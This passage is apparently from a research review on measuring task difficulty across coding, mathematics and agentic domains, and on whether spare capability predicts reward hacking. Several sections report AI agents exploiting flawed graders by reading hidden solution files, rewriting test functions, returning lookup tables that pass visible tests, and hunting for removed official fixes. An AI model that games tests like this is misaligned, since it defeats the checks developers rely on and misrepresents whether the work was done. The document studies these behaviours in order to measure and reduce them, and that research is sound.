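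Mertens and colleagues think their slope was shallower than METR's probably because METR's tasks have more clearly defined answers. The subject alone can't explain the difference, since the slope was also shallow for computing and mathematics jobs. Mertens and colleagues put all the necessary information in the prompt, limited answers to 700 words and had people judge the results. This format may remove much of what makes a long job hard, such as finding the right files or recovering from an early mistake. So a slope measured for coding applies only to coding tasks with a similar format and grader.

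A correction for both problems uses a separate horizon *h* and slope β for each domain:

corrected slack = β<sub>domain</sub> × log<sub>2</sub>(*h*<sub>domain</sub> / *t*)

The result is in logits. Suppose that separate measurements for the invented agent show a 4-hour horizon in coding, 8 hours in mathematics and 2 hours in server configuration:

| | Bug fix | Competition problem | Server configuration |
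|---|---|---|---|
| Slack before correction | 2 doublings | 2 doublings | 2 doublings |
| Slack with separate horizons | 2 doublings | 3 doublings | 1 doubling |
| Slope | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Corrected slack | 1.2 logits | 2.4 logits | 0.2 logits |
| Chance of success | 77% | 92% | 55% |

The correction makes slack comparable for a typical task of each length, but it can't make human time a better predictor of how hard an individual task is for the agent. The agent might still complete the server task every time or never.

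### Tasks that depend on judgment

Many agentic tasks have no automatic test of success. Models lagged on those that Kinniment and colleagues included in METR's November 2026 update, such as designing evaluations. But Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

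Slack is hard to measure from these ratings because an agent's capacity depends on the standard the judges set, and lowering it slightly could turn most failures into successes. A standard for useful evaluations may not be as strict as a set of software tests, so two doublings of slack on one may not correspond to two doublings on the other, even if researchers time people on both.

Judges also disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals, had them discuss their disagreements, and kept 92 pairs on which the preferences were clear. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was only about 37% of the way from guessing to human agreement. A 50% time horizon would be meaningless on this test, because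 guessing succeeds half the time however long the task takes.

Agents' performance can be uneven even within AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). The two success rates, 79% and 25%, differ by 2.4 logits. If each doubling of task length lowers success by 0.6 logits, length alone would explain the gap only if the coding tasks took people about 16 times as long as the checks. Otherwise, the two kinds of work need separate time horizons, although both would usually count as agentic software tasks.

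### What a nat or a token buys

The solve rate is the best candidate for a unit of slack that means the same across tasks, because a given amount of slack gives repeated sampling about the same chance of success on a proof as on a server configuration. The budget is harder to compare because attempts use different amounts of resources.

Suppose a researcher can use 10 million tokens on each task. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens on a competition problem and 100,000 on an agentic task, the researcher can make 1,000 attempts at the problem and 100 at the agentic task. Capacity is then ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, in mathematics and ln 100, or 4.6 nats, in the agentic domain. If the base model solves each task on 1% of attempts, slack is 2.3 nats on the competition problem and zero on the agentic task. The search almost always solves the competition problem but solves the agentic task only 63% of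 the time. Researchers therefore have to decide whether to hold the number of attempts or the amount of computation equal.

Reinforcement learning makes slack harder to compare across these domains. KL divergence adds up over tokens, so a total of 5 nats might be a large change to a short mathematical answer and a trivial one to a long agentic run. Researchers would have to measure the divergence, and how much of it was useful, separately in each domain.

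Solution length has no comparable unit across domains. Measuring it in bits under one reference model would give little weight to the standard text in a server's configuration file, but the number of alternative solutions could still differ greatly between that file and a proof.

### Rating a task's demands by rubric

A possible fifth scale rates what a task requires without using anyone's results. Zhou and colleagues developed the best-known version, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). For each of 18 demands, a rubric describes levels from 0 to 5 or more, with three example questions per level, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate new questions. A puzzle about who would look for a marble in the wrong place might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes ADeLe as covering 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks.

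Researchers measure a model's ability on a demand by looking at how its success falls as the level of that demand rises. Unlike in item response theory, neither the ability nor the difficulty depends on which other models took the test. A rubric can also rate a task that no model has solved, or one that every model solves. In principle, researchers could use the same rubrics to rate an exploit and the honest solution, provided they already know the exploit.

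Rating demands separately is particularly useful for comparing domains. A competition problem may need advanced quantitative reasoning and little else, while configuring a server may take many easy steps. ADeLe rates volume separately to account for tasks that combine a lot of material. Ten simple additions are harder to get entirely right than one, but they don't require more mathematical ability. Human time and solve rates mix these two sources of difficulty.

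The main objection is that the levels may not be evenly spaced. The step from level 3 to level 4 may differ in size between logical reasoning and specialist knowledge, so a surplus of one level could have a different effect on each demand. Measuring slack also requires combining the 18 differences between ability and demand into one number. Taking the smallest difference makes sense if every ability is indispensable, but in some tasks a solver can make up for missing knowledge by reasoning or searching the web. For predicting success, Zhou and colleagues recommend a statistical predictor trained on the model's past results over a direct comparison of the ability and demand profiles. The predictor works better, but it gives a probability of success instead of a difference between capacity and difficulty.

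ADeLe's evidence also comes from text questions, not from long tasks with tools. Ge and colleagues tested a related idea on agentic coding. A language model with access to the reference solution and the tests rated each task on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge it needed and how easy it was to check. A regression then converted the ratings into difficulty in logits. On all four coding benchmarks, this method predicted success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did. Calibrating the ratings this way solves the problem of unequal steps, but the resulting difficulties again depend on which agents supplied the data.

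### Which scales are usable in each domain

None of the scales makes slack comparable across all three domains without correction. Item response theory with a separate ability for each domain comes closest when many agents have attempted the tasks, because slack measured this way converts directly into a chance of success. For a single model, the solve rate is better, at least on tasks hard enough for the model to fail often.

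| Scale | Coding | Mathematics | Agentic tasks | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRT difficulty | Good | Good, except on problems that every model solves | Usable if the scaffold stays the same | A separate ability for each domain, and slack multiplied by discrimination |
| Human time | Good over a wide range, poor between 2 and 30 minutes | Usable if researchers time people instead of guessing | Usable for automatically graded work, not yet for judgment | A separate horizon and slope for each domain, and one rule for counting human failures |
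| Base-model solve rate | Good with strict tests | Good if answers are hard to guess | Sound but expensive | A separate count of honest successes, and a budget measured in each domain |
| Solution length | Usable among similar tasks in one language | Poor | Poor | Length in bits, with a separate capacity and slope for each kind of task |
| Rubric ratings | Promising | Promising | Largely untested on long tasks | Calibration against success rates, and rubrics for using tools |

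The corrections for human time require tasks of widely varying length in each domain. With a hundred server-configuration tasks that each take an hour, researchers could measure how often an agent succeeds at that length, but they couldn't measure the slope, and they could find the horizon only if the success rate happened to be 50%. To measure the slope or the horizon, they need some tasks short enough for the agent to complete reliably and others long enough for it to fail. For the best current models, finding tasks that are long enough is the expensive part.

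## Whether slack predicts proxy exploitation

If the slack argument is right, exploitation should rise with slack, whether researchers increase slack by giving a more capable system the same task or by giving the same system an easier task. Early experiments varied capacity and partly supported this prediction. Most of the later experiments that varied the task found the opposite.

### Early evidence from more capable agents

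Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained reinforcement learning agents on the proxies and scored the agents on the true rewards. They varied optimization power, which they define as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They did this mostly by changing the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000, but also by changing training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

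More powerful agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. The true reward fell with five of the nine proxies, and with four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true goal is a short average commute, but the proxy rewards a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which left its passengers stuck but raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down.

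The sudden drops fit the slack argument well. The smaller networks had enough capacity to merge but not enough to find the trick that scored better. But these experiments can't show which kind of slack matters, because extra capacity raises task slack and exploit slack by the same amount. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the difficulty of either the task or the exploit while holding the other fixed.

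### Harder tasks bring more exploitation

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* comes close to doing this. Its agents clean data, search logs and speed up programs in an environment with natural shortcuts. In one log search, the honest solution takes about eight tool calls, but an agent can copy the answer from a leftover metadata file in two. Each step has a standard version and a hard version, which has 2 to 10 times as much data and adds decoys, tighter limits on time and memory, and extra hidden checks. Both versions have the same exploits. The median honest solution takes 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones, so by this measure every agent has nearly one doubling less slack on the hard tasks.

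Exploitation rose in all 13 models:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Each model attempted 40 task instances, most with several separately scored steps, so a rise as small as Claude Sonnet 4.5's could be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain a rise in every model.

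Difficulty may not fully explain the exploitation, because honest work is also less certain to pass in the hard versions. When the benchmark linked steps into chains, exploitation jumped at the fifth step, the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. Agents may cheat more when they can't verify their own work, even if the work is no harder.

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, used simpler tasks, which makes the change in difficulty easier to interpret. Five models played three text games with access to a file system. It contained a hidden file with the solution and source code with a bug that players could exploit. Each game had five levels of difficulty:

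| Game | What changed | Easiest | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves used to shuffle the board | 5 | 50 |

Each model played each game ten times at each level, for 750 runs in total. For most models and games, the share of runs with an exploit rose steadily with difficulty. Some exploits may not have been deliberate, since an agent might open a file out of curiosity, but curiosity alone wouldn't explain why the rate rises with difficulty.

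The loss of slack in the games also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi grows from 7 moves to 127, or 4.2 doublings, but the same short program solves both versions. In Wordle, a person who wins within two guesses may finish sooner than one who needs six, so the harder version could appear easier when difficulty is measured by human time.

Difficulty has a similar effect during training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming exercises that it could pass by rewriting the function that ran the tests. They compared three equal-sized sets of problems, with starting solve rates of 20%, 38% and 49%, and trained the model ten times in each setting. On the hardest set, exploits came to outnumber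 correct solutions in every run. On the easiest set, this happened in 60% of runs, and exploitation started about 70 steps later in the 400-step runs. Doubling the length of the easy runs made little difference.

With ten runs in each group, the difference between 100% and 60% could still be chance (p is about 0.09 on Fisher's exact test). The delay is much clearer, with a p-value below 0.001. The training method, GRPO, suggests a reason for it. Wong and colleagues divided each attempt's reward, measured from its group's average, by the group's standard deviation. If a share *p* of the group passes and we ignore partial credit, each passing attempt gets an advantage of

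√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

A passing attempt's advantage is 2.0 when 20% of attempts pass and 1.0 when 49% pass. The first exploit the model happens to find therefore gets about twice as much reinforcement on a typical hard problem as on a typical easy one. Honest solutions get the same advantage, but on hard problems there are fewer of them to reinforce alongside the exploit.

### What agents do when honest work stalls

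In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) ran frontier coding models three times each on 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM, three large open-source projects. Nearly every model searched for the official fixes, although Gui had removed every trace of them. Models typically began by working on the problem itself and searched the project's history only after that stalled. When they found nothing there, some searched the whole file system. Searches for the fixes were concentrated on the hardest problems and were rare on easy ones.

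Gui selected difficult tasks by the standard deviation of their rewards over repeated attempts, which is a poor scale of difficulty. For a pass-or-fail reward, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the model's success rate, so it is 0.3 both for a task the model solves 10% of the time and for one it solves 90% of the time. It identifies tasks near the limit of a model's ability but doesn't show which side of the limit they are on.

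*Breaking Bad* (2026) measured a direction in models' activations that represents a task going badly, and its results fit this sequence. In 85% of the transcripts with cheating, the signal was higher in the three turns before the cheating than ten to twenty turns earlier. This rise distinguished cheating runs from honest ones with an AUC of 0.77. But 73% of the honest runs also reached the level at which other runs cheated, so a failing task seems to make cheating more likely, but not to trigger it at a fixed threshold.

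In the extreme case, no honest solution can pass the task, so task slack is negative for every agent. GPT-5.6 still cheated in 86% of 120 episodes on impossible coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which shows that an agent can cheat without spare capacity on the task.

### More capable models don't always cheat more

Recent comparisons between models give mixed results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had smaller gaps between visible and hidden test results. The gap also grew with project size, and its 90th percentile rose by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference solution's lines of code. Both results contradict the simple prediction that more slack leads to more exploitation, since the gap was largest where slack was smallest.

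These results are weaker evidence about exploitation, though. Code size explained about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more of the gap came from features that didn't work together or missed edge cases, so stronger models may simply write better software.

The lookup-table compiler was a clear exploit, and it shows how a lack of task slack can lead to one. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the program that scored best on the visible tests, which was the lookup table. If the agent had been able to write a compiler that passed every visible test, the lookup table could not have outscored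 it.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less exploitation in larger models trained on tasks that combine text and images. The exploitation rate was still 11.9% with 32 billion parameters and an improved reward.

In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend between generations of models. They planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work, such as proving conjectures, writing stories and playing chess. On matched tasks, earlier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less even when they found an opportunity, so an inability to find the flaws can't explain the difference.

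Models differ in their tendency to cheat as well as their ability. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and never exploited a flaw on the standard versions, while o3 completed 87.9% and exploited flaws 11.8% of the time. Across the 13 models, success and exploitation rates correlate at only about 0.26. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model and have similar success rates, but V3 exploited flaws 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%. They differ mainly in their post-training, which was mostly reinforcement learning for R1-Zero.

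*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from comparisons between models, because training, prompts and tasks also differ in those comparisons. Experiments that keep the model fixed and change the task are more informative about slack, and in most of them exploitation rises as task slack falls.

### Task slack and exploit slack pull in opposite directions

If exploitation depends on both kinds of slack, making the flaw harder to use should reduce it. Roth and colleagues tested this in Wordle with six levels of exploit difficulty. At the lowest level, the prompt gave the solution file's location. At the highest, they encrypted the file, put it in a crowded file system and stored the key elsewhere. Over 30 games per model at each level, exploitation fell steadily as the file became harder to find and read. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every game at the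 lowest level and in none at the others. A prompt that gives a file's location could look like permission to open it, so the lowest level may exaggerate the effect.

The leaked-answer experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* is similar evidence. When the hint stated the answer plainly, as "12", Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached nearly the maximum reward within a few training steps. Hints such as "3×3+3" slowed it down, but its final reward was almost the same. The paper concludes that a model exploits a flaw when doing so is easier than solving the task. The experiment supports this only in part, because even three steps of arithmetic were probably easier than most of the problems. A stricter test would make the hint harder to decode than the problem is to solve, and check whether the model goes back to solving the problem.

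A simple model shows how the two kinds of slack could combine. Suppose an agent works honestly first, looks for an exploit only if that fails, and is always willing to use one. If the two attempts are independent and slack is in logits, then

chance of exploitation = (1 − σ(task slack)) × σ(exploit slack)

where σ is the logistic curve. With an exploit slack of 2, the agent exploits the flaw 10% of the time when its task slack is also 2, 44% of the time when its task slack is 0, and 78% of the time when its task slack is −2. Making the task harder increases exploitation, and making the exploit harder reduces it, as in the Wordle experiments.

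Extra capacity raises both slacks, so its effect depends on whether the exploit or the task is harder. It also depends on whether the exploit scores higher than honest work. An agent that has passed every test honestly gains nothing by cheating. But if the exploit scores higher, as stopping the car on the ramp did, an agent that wants the highest score will use the exploit whenever it can, and the chance is just σ(exploit slack). If the task and the exploit differ in difficulty by 4 logits, the chances are:

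| Agent's capacity | Exploit easier than task, same score | Exploit harder than task, same score | Exploit harder than task, higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 logits below the easier one | 12% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Halfway between them | 78% | 1.4% | 12% |
| 2 logits above the harder one | 12% | 0.2% | 88% |

The last column resembles the results of Pan and colleagues, where the true reward fell once agents became capable enough. In the first column, exploitation rises with capacity and then falls, because the strongest agents can do the task. That could explain why some studies find that stronger models exploit more and others that they exploit less, but so could differences in willingness.

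The original slack argument is about the last column, and some recent evidence supports it. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. To pass every test, a model had to solve the problem for the other tests and also write a special case for the faulty one. This exploit can't be easier than the task, because it includes doing the task, and it scores higher than an honest solution. On average, models exploited the easy problems at one of the highest rates among the study's eight settings, while the hard problems were not among the top three.

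The same study increased models' reasoning effort, which adds capacity without changing the model. All six models exploited flaws more often at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model had at least one setting where the effect reversed. These mixed results make sense if capacity helps with both honest work and exploits.

### The two slacks during training

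A similar result follows from solve rates, without assuming that the agent tries honest work first. If training or selection keeps the base model's mix of passing attempts, the odds that a pass is an exploit stay at *p*<sub>exploit</sub> / *p*<sub>task</sub>, the ratio of its solve rates by cheating and by honest work. Taking logarithms gives

log-odds that a pass is an exploit = *D*<sub>task</sub> − *D*<sub>exploit</sub> = exploit slack − task slack

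with both difficulties in nats. Capacity cancels, so more optimization produces more passes of both kinds but doesn't change the proportion of exploits among them. Suppose the base model cheats successfully in 0.1% of attempts:

| Honest solve rate | Share of passes that are exploits |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

The task becomes 4.6 nats harder from the first row to the last, while the difficulty of the exploit stays the same. If a developer trained only on the hardest problems, exploits would therefore make up a much larger share of the behavior that training reinforces, even if the tests were equally good on every problem.

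A limit on total optimization, such as a KL budget, does little to prevent an exploit that is close to the model's existing behavior. Wahi describes a production system in which rewriting a prompt to use an AI judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% but did not make the system more precise at identifying defects.

The proportion of exploits changes during real training. In Wong and colleagues' runs, exploits went from rare to dominant. One likely reason is that rewriting the test function works on every problem, while an honest solution works on only one. Each success with the exploit therefore makes it more likely on all the other problems, so exploit slack grows faster than task slack during training.

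### What remains of the slack argument

The slack argument is right that an agent can't use a flaw it lacks the capacity to find. A weak agent therefore can't use difficult exploits, and a proxy that worked well for one generation of models can fail suddenly with the next. The evidence doesn't support the further claim that an agent at the limit of its ability will behave as intended. That claim holds only if every flaw is harder to use than the task is to solve. Reading a leftover answer file or editing a test takes very little capacity, and agents are most likely to do it when they can't finish the task honestly.

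Task slack alone predicts exploitation poorly, and for easy exploits it usually predicts in the wrong direction. Exploit slack is a better predictor, but it is also insufficient alone, because an agent that can do the task easily may have no reason to cheat. A good prediction needs both, plus a measure of the particular model's tendency to cheat.

### The measures of difficulty behind these results

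These studies used very different measures, and several don't correspond to any of the four candidate scales:

| Study | What varied | Measure | Nearest scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Agent | Network size, training time, precision of actions, quality of observations | None | True reward fell for five of nine proxies |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Task | Median tool calls in honest solutions | Solution length in actions | More exploitation on hard tasks |
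| Roth and colleagues | Task | Game settings | None | More exploitation on hard levels |
| Roth and colleagues | Exploit | How well the solution file was hidden | None | Less exploitation when hidden better |
| Wong and colleagues | Task | Starting solve rate | Base-model solve rate | Later exploitation on easy problems, and in fewer runs |
| Gui | Task | Standard deviation of reward | Solve rate, indirectly | Attempts concentrated on hard tasks |
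| Zhao and colleagues | Task | Lines of code in the reference solution | Solution length | Larger gaps on large projects |
| *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* | Exploit | Steps of arithmetic in the hint | Solution length | Slower exploitation, same final reward |
| Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | Task | Easy and hard sets of a benchmark | None | High rates on easy problems, where the exploit includes the task |

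None of these studies used expert completion time or difficulties fitted by item response theory. Their results can't be combined into one curve, because nobody knows how many extra tool calls add as much difficulty as an extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi. No published study seems to have compared how well several scales predict exploitation, and Phan and colleagues list task difficulty among the factors that still need investigation.

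### An experiment to compare the scales

A direct comparison would need the same tasks rated on all four scales, with the difficulty of each exploit measured as well. Researchers could prepare every task in three versions:

- An honest version with strict tests and no known flaw, to measure the difficulty of the task.
- An exploit version with a planted flaw, in which the instructions ask the solver to pass the tests without doing the task. This measures the difficulty of the exploit and removes most of the effect of unwillingness to cheat.
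- An open version with the same flaw and ordinary instructions, to measure how often agents choose to exploit it.

The honest and exploit versions would provide both difficulties on each scale:

| Scale | Difficulty of the task | Difficulty of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | Fitted to many agents' results on the honest version | Fitted to many agents' results on the exploit version |
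| Human time | How long experts take to do the task | How long experts take to pass without doing it |
| Base-model solve rate | Share of attempts that succeed honestly | Share of attempts that succeed by exploiting the flaw |
| Solution length | Bits in the shortest known solution | Bits in the shortest known exploit |

The researchers should assign easy and hard flaws to tasks at random. If hard tasks tended to have easy flaws, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of flaw difficulty. They should also estimate difficulty from different agents than the ones whose cheating they want to predict. The solve rate is an exception because it is specific to a particular model, but they can still measure it on the first two versions and predict behaviour on the third.

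For each scale, they could then fit

log-odds of exploitation = *w* + β<sub>task</sub> × (task slack) + β<sub>exploit</sub> × (exploit slack)

where *w* is the model's willingness to cheat. The simple slack argument predicts that β<sub>task</sub> is positive. If agents cheat when honest work fails, β<sub>task</sub> should be negative and β<sub>exploit</sub> positive. If only the relative ease of the exploit matters, the two coefficients should be equal and opposite. Exploits that score higher than honest work would need a separate fit, because the expected signs are different.

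The main test is whether the equation predicts exploitation in a domain left out of the fit. Researchers could fit it to coding and mathematics, predict exploitation on agentic tasks, and then repeat this, leaving out each of the other domains in turn. They would need to measure capacity for both honest work and exploits in the left-out domain, but could do so from the first two versions without looking at how often agents cheat on the third. A scale whose units change between domains should fail this test even if it fits well within each domain.

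The comparison also needs a suitable baseline, because models differ so much in how often they cheat that predicting each model's average rate for every task would already look accurate. A useful scale should also predict which tasks a given model will cheat on.

The experiment would be large but feasible. Detecting a rise in exploitation from 10% to 15% with 80% power takes nearly 700 independent runs in each condition. Human time would probably be the most expensive scale. For the honest versions alone, people would need about 1,800 hours to complete 300 tasks three times each, assuming the tasks average one hour and half of attempts succeed. The human attempts behind METR's original suite took longer than that, but tasks this short would leave the best current models with several doublings of slack on nearly all of them. Covering tasks that such models often fail would cost many times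 more.

Agents would also find flaws that nobody planted. If an unplanned exploit is easier than the planted one, the measured exploit slack is too low, and the agent will seem to cheat more than any scale predicts. Researchers would have to read a sample of the passing runs, add each new exploit to the exploit version and measure that version's difficulty again. They should also record failed attempts to cheat, since an agent that searches for a missing answer file has shown that it is willing to cheat.
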